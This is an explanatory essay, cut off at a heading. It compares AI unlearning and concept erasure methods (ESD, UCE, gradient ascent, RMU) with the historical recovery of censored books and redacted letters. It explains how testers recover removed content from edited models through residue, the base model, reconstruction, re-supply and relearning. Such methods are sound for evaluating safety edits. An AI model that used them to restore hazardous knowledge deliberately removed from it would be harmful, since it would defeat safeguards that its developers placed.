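# Whether content removed from AI models can be recovered, compared with the recovery of expurgated and redacted texts

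## What it means to remove content from a book, a document or a model

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes change a finished model so that it no longer produces a particular object, artistic style, fact or skill. Other researchers then test whether the removed content comes back. For centuries, censors and archivists similarly removed content from books and documents, and later scholars recovered much of it, though not all. In both cases, the question is whether someone who has the edited text or model can recover the missing part, perhaps with outside help.

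One example is the Library of Congress' copy of the letters of Saint Jerome, which the Paris printer Charlotte Guillard published in 1546 with a commentary by the humanist scholar Erasmus of Rotterdam. Church authorities had already censured his annotations by then. An official censor later struck out passages in this copy in dark brown ink, according to the library's *Tantalizingly Incomplete* (2024), but the rest of the text remained readable. A note on the title page, from 1588, begins "visto y corregido" (inspected and corrected).

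The other example is Stable Diffusion, a publicly released model that draws images from text descriptions. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) edited it to stop it drawing churches. They generated 500 images of a church and ran an image classifier over them, which recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's images and 54.2% of the edited model's. In some images, the edit removed the crosses but left the building. A second method, developed the same year by a group with some of the same members, reduced the figure to 8.4%.

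The two cases are hard to compare mainly because the censor could identify the first and last word of what he had struck out, while nobody can locate what Stable Diffusion learned about churches among its weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does.

### Kinds of removal

Expurgation means removing or altering chosen passages so that the rest of a work may circulate. In a 1572 printing of the *Decretales*, a collection of papal law, a censor covered parts of the commentary with opaque white ink. Bridwell Library's *Censorship* shows the book beside the Spanish Inquisition's printed index, whose instructions he followed exactly. The Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *Erasmus Redacted* describes a 1541 volume of Erasmus, now in Toronto, in which a censor removed pages, glued the remaining leaves together and inked over the text, all in one place.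 Recovery depends heavily on the method, because ink and glue leave the letters in place, whereas cutting out a page removes them. Censors often expurgated a book in order to save it. Heintzelman's *Sandwiching A Forbidden Text* describes volumes that lost some of their text so that their owners could keep the rest.

Redaction means covering or deleting parts of a document before its release. Libraries use "expurgation" and "redaction" loosely, but the timing matters in practice. A censor who expurgates a printed book works on one copy of an edition, and other copies may survive untouched. An office that redacts a file usually releases the only version that outsiders will see. An expurgated book is therefore far more likely to have what textual scholars call a witness, a surviving copy or quotation that attests to a lost or altered passage.

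For AI models, the base model is the model before anyone removed content from it. An edited model is one whose weights a developer changed after training to remove chosen content. Concept erasure is this kind of editing applied to image models, to remove an object, a style or a subject. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge; researchers mostly use the term for language models. In data filtering, the developer removes material from the training data before training starts. If the filter catches all of it, no version of the model ever contains that material.

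The word "unlearning" is used for both removing training data's influence on a model's weights and suppressing content in its outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates these two aims and finds that most methods for generative models attempt only suppression. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between two kinds of concept erasure. Avoidance steers the model away from a concept and may leave its knowledge of the concept intact, while destruction makes the concept itself unlikely. After either kind of edit to erase dogs, a request for a dog can produce a coherent picture of something else. A diffusion model also returns a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters, so the absence of a dog is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

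### How the two kinds of model work

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. In training, the developer adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned image and adjusts the network until it predicts that noise well. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts part of the prediction and repeats, usually dozens of times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

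A separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that stand for its words. Write $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ for the noise that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts in the half-finished image $x_t$ at step $t$, given the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ for its prediction with no prompt. Image generators commonly compute both and exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

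The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. For the prompt "church", this change moves the picture towards a church.

The prompt influences the image through the network's cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies each word's vector $c_i$ by two matrices to produce a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. It compares the keys with vectors from the image to determine how strongly each word affects each region, then mixes in the values in those proportions. Other layers process the image without using the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found that some of these contribute to the features of a car whether or not the word "car" appears in the prompt. Some of the model's information about cars is therefore stored outside the cross-attention layers.

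A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for every possible next token $x_t$, given the tokens so far, $x_{<t}$. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To compute these probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which gives every token a new vector. Researchers call these vectors activations or representations.

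A model stores a fact such as the capital of France only as a tendency of its weights to make "Paris" likely in the right places. Bogen and colleagues point out that there is no clean way to find one training example in the weights and delete it, as one would delete an entry from a database. The storage has some structure, since researchers have changed single facts by altering particular neurons or layers. But a model learns a common fact from thousands of differently worded sentences, and other things it has learned depend on that fact.

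### Four editing methods

Studies of recovery repeatedly examine ESD and UCE, which remove content from image models, and gradient ascent and RMU, which remove it from text models. All four methods are still in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD and UCE as baselines. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU the same way.

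Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is the method behind the 54.2% figure for churches. It reverses the sign of the bracket in the guidance formula and trains the result into the weights. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the frozen weights of the base model, $n_c$ for the noise that the base model predicts with the prompt, $n_0$ for the noise that it predicts without one, and $\eta$ for the strength of the edit. In this notation the loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives for the method is

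$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \big[n_0 - \eta\,(n_c - n_0)\big]\big\|_2^2$$

The training target is the base model's prediction without a prompt, minus the contribution of "church". After training, a request for a church pushes the picture away from churches. The developer needs only the concept's name, not new images, because the edited model generates the half-finished images of churches and the base model supplies both predictions. In terms of probabilities, the aim is $P_\theta(x) \propto P_{\theta^*}(x) / P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}$, so the more confidently the base model would label an image a church, the rarer that image becomes.

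The effect of an edit depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. With Van Gogh as the target, it removes his style when his name is in the prompt and barely affects other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and also removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. A larger $\eta$ likewise removes more of the target but does more damage to other content. When Gandikota and colleagues raised $\eta$ from 1 to 10 in an edit against nudity, the share of cases removed rose from 83% to 92%, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary objects fell by 34% instead of 7%.

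Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ by a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{old} c_j\|_2^2$$

Here $E$ is the set of concepts to edit, $P$ the set to preserve, and $v_i^*$ the output that the editor wants for concept $i$. To erase a painter's style, the editor sets $v_i^* = W^{old} c_*$, where $c_*$ is the vector for something general such as "art". The first sum pulls the painter's name towards "art", and the second holds the preserved names in place. Since this is a least-squares problem, it has an exact solution. Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the vectors of the edited concepts, the columns of $V$ their target outputs and the columns of $B$ the vectors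 of the preserved concepts, and let $\top$ mark a transposed matrix. Then

$$W = \big(V A^\top + W^{old} B B^\top\big)\big(A A^\top + B B^\top\big)^{-1}$$

A computer can calculate the edit in under a minute, and the authors could erase about 100 artists at once before image quality suffered. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that the method applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Because every weight outside those projections keeps its old value, including the weights in layers that process only the image, the edit is more like changing an entry in a book's index than cutting a passage from its text.

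Gradient ascent is the simplest of the methods for language models. The developer collects a forget set, the examples that the model should lose, and runs training backwards on it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, take the ordinary training loss for a passage of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

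and maximise it, where normal training minimises it. Each step makes the passage less probable. The loss has no ceiling, so the developer has to choose where to stop, and many versions add a second term that holds the model near its old behaviour on other text. Jang and colleagues proposed a working test of when a model has forgotten a passage. They measure how often it predicts the next token correctly, and how much of the continuation it reproduces from openings of different lengths. Once both scores are no higher than the average for text that the model never saw in training, they count the passage as forgotten.

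Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Let $M(t)$ be the activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model under training, $M_0(t)$ the same activation in the base model, $u$ a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ a number that sets its size. Averaged over the tokens of each text, the loss is

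$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{forget}\,\|M(t) - c\,u\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{retain}\,\|M(t) - M_0(t)\|_2^2$$

On forget-set text, the first term pushes every activation towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little usable information. The second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes the weights of only three layers. The developers chose general Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They had also collected texts closer in subject to the forget set, but the method worked better with quite different material, which did not reteach the model what it was meant to lose.

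### The standard for complete removal

Complete removal from a document is simple to describe. A printer who resets the page without the passage makes a page that never contained it, and anyone with the original can compare the two word by word. The usual standard for models is based on the same idea. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves like one retrained on the same data without the information in question. Many researchers call retraining the "gold standard", a phrase that Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep in quotation marks.

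The standard works well when the content is a list of training examples. In a 2023 competition that Liu describes, the organisers trained a small network on photographs of faces and marked some of the photographs for forgetting. They also retrained 512 models without the marked photographs and kept those models secret. Entrants had to edit the original network into 512 models that matched the retrained ones. On the organisers' measure, the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry 0.12 and plain gradient ascent 0.06. A developer can also plan for deletion by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that deleting an example requires retraining only one model. For large models, the first obstacle is the amount of computation that retraining takes. The retraining on filtered data that produced Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor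 time.

A developer who retrains a model to remove a concept has no such list. Suppose the concept is Spiderman, an example from Bogen and colleagues. Removing every copyrighted picture of the character would leave photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing every picture that contains comic books, spiders, red, blue or human figures would probably be enough, but it would remove most other pictures too. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted image of Mickey Mouse among them. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

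The boundaries of a fact are also unclear. Liu takes the statement that Biden is the US president, which was true when he wrote, and asks whether forgetting Biden includes forgetting the colour of Biden's cat. It is not clear either how a model that was never trained on text about Biden should answer questions about him. It might spread probability evenly across the possible answers or be confidently wrong, and the same edit would be judged differently depending on which of these it was compared with. So someone has to decide what the concept includes before anyone can retrain a model without it.

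Even for a single definite data point, it may be impossible to tell from the finished model whether the point was used in training. Liu gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that lie exactly on it. Removing one point and refitting produces the same line. That line still passes through the removed point's position, so a person who had only the line and the point's horizontal position could work out its vertical position.

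The retrained model can also serve as a never-trained control in testing. This is a comparable model that never saw the content, so it shows what a test produces when there is nothing to find. Jang and colleagues make a similar comparison without training a second model, by comparing the forgotten passage with unseen text in the same model.

### What a tester can reach

A probe is a test for traces of removed content, done by changing a model's inputs, internal activations or weights. Testers can use only the probes that their access to the model allows.

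At the lowest level of access, a tester can type prompts and see the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities, as a customer can over the internet. *The WMDP Benchmark* tests models at this level with multiple-choice questions. At the next level, the tester can also see the activations, which are the model's internal vectors, and train a small classifier to identify the right answer from them. This can reveal knowledge that the model has but does not express. A tester who also has the weights can search for input vectors that no typed prompt would produce, or train the model further until the removed content or ability returns, which is called relearning. Everyone has this level of access when a developer publishes a model's weights.

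Some testers also have access to the base model. Lu and colleagues use the base model to begin an image of an erased concept, such as a church, and then have the edited model complete it. This extra access makes the probe stronger, but it also makes a success harder to interpret, because the base model may have produced part of any church that appears.

### Four routes back

Removed content can be recovered in four ways, and a single recovery can combine them. One uses residue, which is whatever remains of the content inside the edited book, document or model. Examples are letters still legible under a censor's ink, and layers of an image model that can still generate a picture of a church after an edit has disconnected them from the word "church".

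The second route to recovery is to consult another copy. The Jerome in Washington has lost its last leaves, which held a letter from the printing house warning readers of Erasmus's errors. The Library of Congress cannot tell for certain whether a censor removed them or they were lost through neglect. Its staff read the letter in images of a complete copy at the George Peabody Library in Baltimore. For an edited model, the other copy is the base model. Stable Diffusion's original weights are public, so a person who wants images of churches can use those instead of the edited version, but doing so doesn't show how well the edit worked.

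Reconstruction means working out the removed content from content that was kept. A reader may infer a deleted objection from the reply printed after it. A model that has had churches removed but still has stone buildings, towers and crosses might combine these into something a viewer would call a church. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model could produce a particular deleted telephone number from what it has learned about telephone numbers in general. The content used for reconstruction remains even when the passage or the examples have been removed perfectly.

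Re-supply means bringing the content back from an outside source rather than finding it in the edited object. The owner of an expurgated book might copy the missing lines into the margin from a friend's copy. With a model, the outside source can be a prompt that describes the content in detail, a picture that the base model began, or new training data. The source can be less obvious than when a reader openly consults another copy, because the tester passes the content through the edited model, and an observer who sees it come out may think the model had kept it.

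The routes are hardest to separate in relearning, where a tester trains the edited model further. If the model draws churches after training on pictures of churches, those pictures may have supplied everything. If it was trained only on pictures of boats, the churches came from something it had retained. Most experiments fall between these two cases, so a tester can give the never-trained control the same training and compare how quickly the two models learn to draw churches. If the edited model learns much faster, it had kept something useful, which could be the church itself or only the parts needed to rebuild one.

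## How scholars recovered expurgated texts

### Hebrew books in Italy

Censors in sixteenth-century Italy usually expurgated Hebrew books by inking words out, which left much of the censored text on the page beneath the ink. In September 1553 the authorities in Rome burned the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. The following May a papal bull ordered Jews to surrender every book that contained blasphemies against Jesus. They could keep their other Hebrew books, though in practice only after expurgation. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Hebrew Books*, owners took their books to the local office of the Inquisition, where a reviser crossed out anything he thought insulted or contradicted Christianity. The owners paid for the work and got the books back with the reviser's certificate, usually on the last page.

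Few Christian theologians knew enough Hebrew to expurgate Hebrew books, and the Church did not trust Jews to do it, so most of the work went to converts from Judaism (Reeg, 2017, *Codex hebraicus 18 and Codex hebraicus 53*). One of the busiest was Domenico Gerosolimitano, who was born in Jerusalem in 1555, trained as a rabbi in Safed, served the Turkish sultan as a physician and converted in Venice in 1593. *The Manuscripts of Abraham ibn ʿEzra’s Second Commentary on Genesis* (Luis Cobreros, 2023) describes his manual for censors, the *Sefer ha-Ziqquq*, or Book of Expurgation. It gives 20 general rules, then goes through 476 Hebrew books and identifies the passages to change or delete, so a curious reader could also have used it to find them. He finished the first version in 1596 and kept adding to it. In a note probably written in 1612, he counted 29,011 works he had expurgated, most of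 them printed books.

One reviser might cross out many passages in a book while another barely touched a second copy of it, and some took bribes to certify books they had left almost intact. Revisers also made mistakes, as when Laurentius Franguellus, a convert who worked with Domenico in Mantua, struck a word meaning "knowledge" from a prayer because he took it for the title of the Talmud.

Even where revisers had crossed out text properly, in many books their ink faded over the centuries until the print showed through again. The Brooklyn bookseller Israel Mizrahi describes a set of the Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, printed in Italy between 1559 and 1562. A censor had crudely crossed out references to gentile religions in its commentary, and the words are now partly visible. But the ink was also acidic, and where a reviser had applied it heavily, the paper often crumbled and the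 words were lost. From the end of the sixteenth century, revisers who objected to a long passage often cut out the whole leaf. Most Italian copies of the first three editions of Joseph Albo's *Ikkarim*, a work of Jewish philosophy, lack several leaves from the middle for this reason.

Many owners restored erased passages with chemicals or wrote them in the margins instead of waiting for the ink to fade, although the penalties included large fines and prison. Bridwell Library's *Hebrew expurgations* shows a Hebrew Psalms of 1487 in which one censor inked out several words of the commentary on Psalm 73 and a second censor later glued paper over the entire passage. An owner then removed the paper, leaving glue stains. The Jewish Press describes a book of Jewish law from which a censor had cut three pages on idol worship. An early owner filled its margins with replacements for the censored text,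 mixed with his own clarifications about which gentiles the laws meant. Restoring a text this way can alter it, because the clarifications were not part of what the censor had removed.

### Reading under the ink

Where the covering ink has not faded, imaging can sometimes separate it from the writing below. Multispectral photography records a page at many wavelengths, including some that the eye cannot see, to find one at which the two layers differ. Reeg counts it among the main recent aids to the study of censored Hebrew manuscripts. He used such images when he examined a Hamburg manuscript of the Mishnah from 1416, in which a Jewish corrector had erased the word for "gentiles" in a rule about blessings and written an abbreviation for "idolaters" instead. Reeg prints both words, and we can be confident of the erased one because other copies of the Mishnah still have it.

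Scholars had no such check for the letters between Marie Antoinette and the Swedish count Axel von Fersen. The queen wrote to him secretly between June 1791 and August 1792, while the French royal family was under guard in Paris. Somebody later covered words and whole lines with tight loops of dark ink, adding stray letters to make them harder to read. Michelin, Pottier and Andraud (2021), in *2D macro-XRF to reveal redacted sections of French queen Marie-Antoinette secret correspondence*, first tried imaging the letters in visible and infrared light. The covering ink absorbed almost all the visible light, and both inks became largely transparent in the infrared.

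They had more success with X-ray fluorescence. A scanner moves a narrow X-ray beam over the page point by point. Each element the beam strikes gives off X-rays at its own characteristic energies, so the scanner can map the iron or copper in a line of handwriting. All the inks in the letters were made with iron sulphate, but iron sulphate of that period contained varying amounts of copper and zinc, so two batches of ink that looked identical could still differ chemically.

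In the best case, the original writing contained far more copper than the ink covering it, so a map of copper alone made the words "non pas sans vous" (not without you) legible. Usually no single element gave enough contrast. In another letter, both inks contained copper, but the ratio of copper to iron was about 0.6 in the covering ink and 0.2 in the writing, so mapping where the ratio fell below 0.6 revealed the hidden phrase. For some pages with writing on both sides, the researchers had to combine maps of iron, copper and zinc statistically to separate the hidden text from the covering ink and the writing on the back. A line ten centimetres long took about four hours to scan, and the whole project took 95 days of scanning and measurement.

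Michelin and colleagues could read 8 of the 15 redacted letters. They recovered nothing from the other 7 because the covering ink was too similar to the ink beneath it. Their measurements also show that the covering inks match inks Fersen was using at the time, so he was probably the censor. His ink changed often until December 1791 and then stayed the same until the following May. He may have written and redacted the later letters from the same supply, which would leave no chemical difference for a scanner to detect.

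So whether a letter could be read seems to have depended on when Fersen changed his ink, not on how carefully he covered the words. In the seven failures, the hidden words are very probably still on the paper, but this method cannot show them. A negative result therefore does not prove that the content is gone, and the same applies to a probe that finds nothing in an edited model.

### The copies that censors missed

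Many copies of Nicolaus Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* have no censor's ink, so readers have never needed to recover the text beneath it. The book, published in 1543 and again in 1566, argued that the earth moves around the sun. In 1616 the Inquisition banned it "until corrected", and in 1620 it issued the corrections, which affected ten places in the text. They removed a remark against the Church Father Lactantius and turned statements about the earth's motion into hypotheses. The Inquisition avoided an outright ban partly because astronomers might need the book's observations to adjust the calendar.

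Starting in the 1970s, the Harvard historian Owen Gingerich spent three decades tracking down every copy he could find of the first two editions. His census lists 277 copies of the first and 324 of the second, according to a press release carried by SpaceNews. He found that owners had corrected about 60% of the copies that were in Italy at the time of the decree and almost none of those elsewhere. According to a review of his work in the London Review of Books, few owners obliterated the passages thoroughly. Some only drew a single line through them, which left them legible, and even cardinals ignored the order.

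No scholar had to recover Copernicus's text. The 1620 order came 77 years after publication, when owners across Europe already had copies, and the Inquisition could not compel most of them. An earlier order in Paris had the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1526 the theologian Noël Béda published an attack on Erasmus, and the king ordered it withdrawn, but the printer had already sold half of his 625 copies (White and Howdeshell, *Heresy and Error*, 2010).

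Scholars used to travel a lot to find an untouched copy of an expurgated book, but now they can often find one by searching a digital library. An essay in Archive Journal gives the example of Conrad Gesner's *History of Animals* (1551). Gesner was a Protestant, and one owner in Pisa disguised his name by redrawing its letters as nonsense. A search of Google Books finds expurgated copies of the work from Spain and Italy, along with a clean one from Austria. Comparing copies shows exactly what a censor removed from a particular one, but not whether the removed words could have been read through his ink.

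### Restoring the Talmud

Censoring a text before printing is more effective than censoring printed copies, because it changes the whole edition. The editors of the Talmud printed at Basel between 1578 and 1581 altered many passages beyond recognition, and a reader who suspected a gap would have found the same changes in any other copy of that edition. Restoring the text required sources from before the censorship.

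Fewer manuscripts of the Talmud survive than its importance might suggest. Katz, in *Surviving Manuscripts of the Talmud*, counts about 68, most of which contain just one or two tractates, the treatises into which the work is divided. Ten manuscripts of the popular tractate Pesachim survive, but only two each of Makkot and Horayot. Only one manuscript, now in Munich, covers the entire Talmud. According to Hadran's *Banned Books*, it includes passages missing from other manuscripts. The nineteenth-century scholar Raphael Rabbinovicz based his collection of variant readings on it. Editors can also use the Venice edition of 1520–23, which was printed before the burning in Rome and is the source of all later editions.

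Some Jewish printers collected the missing passages in separate books instead of restoring them to the text. Winner's Auctions' *Chesronot HaShas* describes a first edition of one such collection (also spelled *Hesronot ha-Shas*), probably printed in Königsberg in 1861. Its 144 pages gather omissions from the Talmud and several of its standard commentaries, so a reader with a censored Talmud could look up what was missing. The printer left out the place and date, and the compiler only hinted that his name was Asher.

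Some editions still omit the recovered words. The Seforim Blog's *ArtScroll and More* (2015) looks at a page of the tractate Sanhedrin where censors removed several lines about the execution of Jesus and his disciples. Four modern editions print these lines, including the Soncino translation and the Steinsaltz edition. The widely used ArtScroll edition does not, although it does indicate that the standard nineteenth-century Vilna edition is missing a section there. Its readers have to look up the recovered passage elsewhere.

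Far fewer copies preserved part of a commentary on Genesis by Abraham ibn Ezra, a twelfth-century scholar from Muslim Spain. Luis Cobreros knows of six manuscripts. In two from the sixteenth century, censors crossed out a section of the introduction that criticised Christian ways of reading the Bible. A seventeenth-century copyist left out most of the same section and noted in the margin that he could not write it because it had already been erased. Two older manuscripts are incomplete or in poor condition. Cobreros recovered the section from the sixth, which belongs to a private collection in New York and is the only complete copy that no censor altered.

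A scanner might still recover the words from the two inked-out manuscripts, but not from the copyist's own copy, which never contained them. Any copy made from an expurgated book has the gap but none of the residue needed for recovery. If the New York manuscript had been lost and the inked-out ones had decayed, later readers would have had only the copyist's note that something was missing.

### Books known from their opponents

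When no copy of a book survives, scholars have to work from what other writers said about it. A quotation is a witness to the words it repeats, but scholars still have to reconstruct the order of the argument and whatever came between the quotations.

The best-preserved example from antiquity is *The True Doctrine*, an attack on Christianity that the Greek philosopher Celsus wrote in about AD 178. Around 70 years later, the Christian theologian Origen answered it in eight books, quoting Celsus passage by passage. Estimates of how much of the original survives in his quotations often reach 70% or more, but they are hard to check because nobody has the complete work. Origen explains in his preface that he changed his method after the opening part, so he covers the beginning of Celsus's work less fully than the rest.

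Much less survives of *Against the Christians*, which Porphyry, another Greek philosopher, wrote in the late third century, reportedly in 15 books. The emperor Constantine ordered its destruction, and two later emperors ordered it burned in 448. The longest Christian replies to it, which were the sources most likely to have quoted it at length, are also lost. In 1916 the German historian Adolf von Harnack assembled 97 fragments and reports of its contents. More than half came from a dialogue by the Christian writer Macarius Magnes, in which a pagan critic raises objections to the New Testament.

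Macarius never names this critic as Porphyry. Harnack believed that the objections came from Porphyry at second hand, while the historian Timothy Barnes argued in 1973 that scholars could not treat them as Porphyry's without independent support. Later editors have disagreed about how much of the material to accept. Excluding all of it would shrink the surviving work by more than half and remove many of its detailed criticisms of the Gospels. Other pieces are securely attributed, such as the argument about the Book of Daniel that Jerome reports under Porphyry's name. Porphyry held that the book's author lived in Judaea in the second century BC, under the king Antiochus IV, and presented events up to his own time as predictions.

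A book's opponents also tend to quote passages that they can answer or that will shock their readers, and they may paraphrase unfairly. So a reconstruction from hostile sources can get individual sentences right and still distort the book as a whole.

After a convert named Nicholas Donin brought 35 accusations against the Talmud in 1239, the authorities in Paris condemned and burned it. Jewish leaders protested that they could not practise their religion without it, and the pope ordered a second investigation. For this, churchmen in Paris produced the *Extractiones de Talmud* in 1245, a Latin translation of 1,922 passages. They chose many of the passages for their anti-Christian content, the kind of content later censors would remove. Cecini (2018), in *New Contributions to the Talmudic Textual Tradition in a Censored Passage*, points out that the collection therefore preserved the texts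 it was meant to condemn.

Cecini's example is a story about a rabbi who drives away a disciple called Yeshu, whom the text identifies with Jesus. The story survives in three Hebrew manuscripts and two early printed editions, but is missing from the main text of the Vilna edition. The Latin translation is extremely literal. When the rabbi tells the disciple to repent, it follows the Hebrew word for word with "revertere in te", or "return into yourself". So where the Latin differs from the known Hebrew text, the translator may well have been working from a manuscript with a different reading.

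The translation also contains explanatory notes that do not appear in any surviving commentary. Most of the explanatory notes in the collection come from Rashi, the leading medieval commentator on the Talmud. One of the unfamiliar notes gives the French word for "horns", and Rashi often explained words in French. The Latin manuscript is evidence that this note existed, but Cecini, who is inclined to attribute it to Rashi, acknowledges that there is no material evidence for the attribution.

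### Why a witness outranks a conjecture

Editors of old texts begin by gathering the surviving manuscripts and working out how they are related. If one manuscript was copied from another that still exists, it adds no independent evidence. The nineteenth-century scholar Michael Friedländer thought the frustrated copyist might have been working from one of the inked-out manuscripts of Ibn Ezra. If so, the two manuscripts count as one source for most purposes, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

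The editor then compares the readings and asks which best explains how the others arose. For instance, a scribe may have skipped a line, or a censor may have replaced an offensive word with a safe one. The editor proposes a reading of their own, called a conjecture, only if none of the surviving readings could be right. A good edition marks conjectures so that readers don't mistake them for manuscript readings.

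Editors turn to witnesses before conjecture because a witness is connected to the original by a chain of copying, even if the chain is long and the scribes made mistakes. An editor arrives at a conjecture by asking what would fit the gap. Its fit is only weak evidence that the author wrote it, since several other phrases might fit just as well.

Fersen's redactions show that a phrase can fit its context and still not be the original. In one copied letter, he covered a phrase and wrote "reached me" above it, so that the sentence said a letter of the 28th had reached him. A reader would have had no reason to doubt this. The X-ray scan showed that the original phrase was "made my happiness". A historian who knew the rest of the correspondence might have guessed that the covered phrase was affectionate, but could not have established its wording without the scan.

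Manuscripts can also be unreliable. Katz notes that many, perhaps most, of the differences between Talmud manuscripts come from copyists who deliberately corrected what they were copying. Some of these corrections are old conjectures that now look like evidence. Editors therefore distrust a reading that removes a difficulty too neatly, and often prefer a harder one that a scribe would have been tempted to simplify. Having several manuscripts helps. Luis Cobreros bases her text of Ibn Ezra on the uncensored manuscript, but in one place takes the word "tribes" from an older, incomplete copy.

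Papyri discovered in Egypt have confirmed some conjectures that editors made about Greek texts centuries earlier, and refuted others. Editors could not settle these conjectures without a new manuscript. A plausible answer from an edited AI model raises a similar problem, because it may be either residue of the removed content or a reconstruction of it.

### Texts that have not come back

The poet Lord Byron's memoirs were completely lost. Byron had given them to his friend Thomas Moore, who sold them to the publisher John Murray. On 17 May 1824, a few days after news of Byron's death reached London, some of his friends and representatives of his family met at Murray's house. They feared the memoirs would harm his reputation and other people's, so they tore up the manuscript and a copy and burned both in the fireplace, over Moore's objections.

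None of the methods of recovery has worked for Byron's memoirs. The fire left no trace of the text, and no other copy has turned up. Several people had read the memoirs, and Moore later wrote a biography of Byron, but their recollections are too slight to rebuild the text from. Nobody had published a reply that quoted the memoirs at length, as Origen did when he replied to Celsus. The memoirs were easier to destroy than Copernicus's book mainly because there were only two copies, both in one room, rather than hundreds across Europe.

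Printed texts can also be lost when the edition is small or the authorities act quickly. William Tyndale's *Parable of the Wicked Mammon*, a Protestant tract, was on a list of books prohibited in England in 1526. White and Howdeshell think it was probably in print by then, but no copy of that date survives. The text is known from a 1528 edition, so if Tyndale revised an earlier one, the wording he changed is lost.

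Such partial losses are easy to overlook because the work itself survived. In about 1242 the authorities in Paris burned 24 cartloads of Hebrew manuscripts, many of them copies of the Talmud. The Talmud survived, but readers lost whatever was unique to those copies, such as unusual readings, corrections by learned owners or commentaries in the margins. Other losses were not caused by censorship. Katz points out that no complete tractate survives in a manuscript from Babylonia or the surrounding region, where the Babylonian Talmud originated, and that the oldest dated manuscript is from 1177. Editors must rely largely on copies made in Europe and North Africa, along with some older fragments from a storeroom in Cairo.

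A few texts that seemed lost have partly survived. Bookbinders often cut up unwanted Hebrew manuscripts and used the parchment to strengthen other books or to cover legal files. *The Destruction and Preservation of Hebrew Books* (Benfatto and Lolli, 2023) introduces ongoing research that uses digital tools to find and identify these fragments. A binding usually yields a leaf or part of one, which can be enough to restore a missing passage but seldom a whole book.

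Recovery depends heavily on how much related material survives, as a much smaller deletion shows. In 1538 Henry VIII ordered the removal of all references to the pope from English service books. In one illuminated missal of about 1418, somebody inked out two words of the phrase "patre nostro papa" (our father the pope) and scraped the third off the parchment. Scraping is a thorough method, but the phrase is easy to restore because it belongs to a known hymn. An equally short deletion from Byron's private memoirs would have been unrecoverable, since there was no comparable text to check.

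### Why the successes are easier to count

Any list of recovered texts makes recovery look more likely than it was, because historians can count a lost text only if they know it existed, and the most complete losses tend to leave no record. Historians call this survivorship bias. Byron's memoirs are on the list of failures because he was famous and several witnesses described the burning. If an obscure author's only manuscript was burned in 1553 and nobody mentioned it, it isn't on any list.

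Survivorship bias affects even the figures that look most solid. Gingerich's 601 copies of *De revolutionibus* are only about half of those printed. They show how many owners corrected their copies, but not how many threw the forbidden book away or burned it. Domenico's total of 29,011 works is a count of what he handled. Many of those books have presumably disappeared, and the total doesn't show what share of his deletions can be read today. The restored passages of the Talmud are those for which a manuscript or early printing happened to survive.

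Researchers who edit AI models know what they tried to remove and can record every attempt to recover it, so they can report a success rate out of a known total if they also publish their failures. Historians seldom have such a total. Michelin and colleagues came close to having one in the Fersen study, where they read eight of 15 letters, because they scanned every redacted passage in the collection and reported the ones they could not read.

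But that collection is also selective, because most of the correspondence between Fersen and the queen was destroyed. Michelin and colleagues suggest that these letters may have been kept because of the mystery of their blacked-out lines.

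## How redacted documents were read

Fersen covered the queen's words with loops of ink. Modern government offices do much the same with black bars drawn by software. A bar can fail to hide the words if they are still in the file beneath it, if the gap shows how much room they took up, or if the office released another copy with the same words uncovered.

### Text left under the bar

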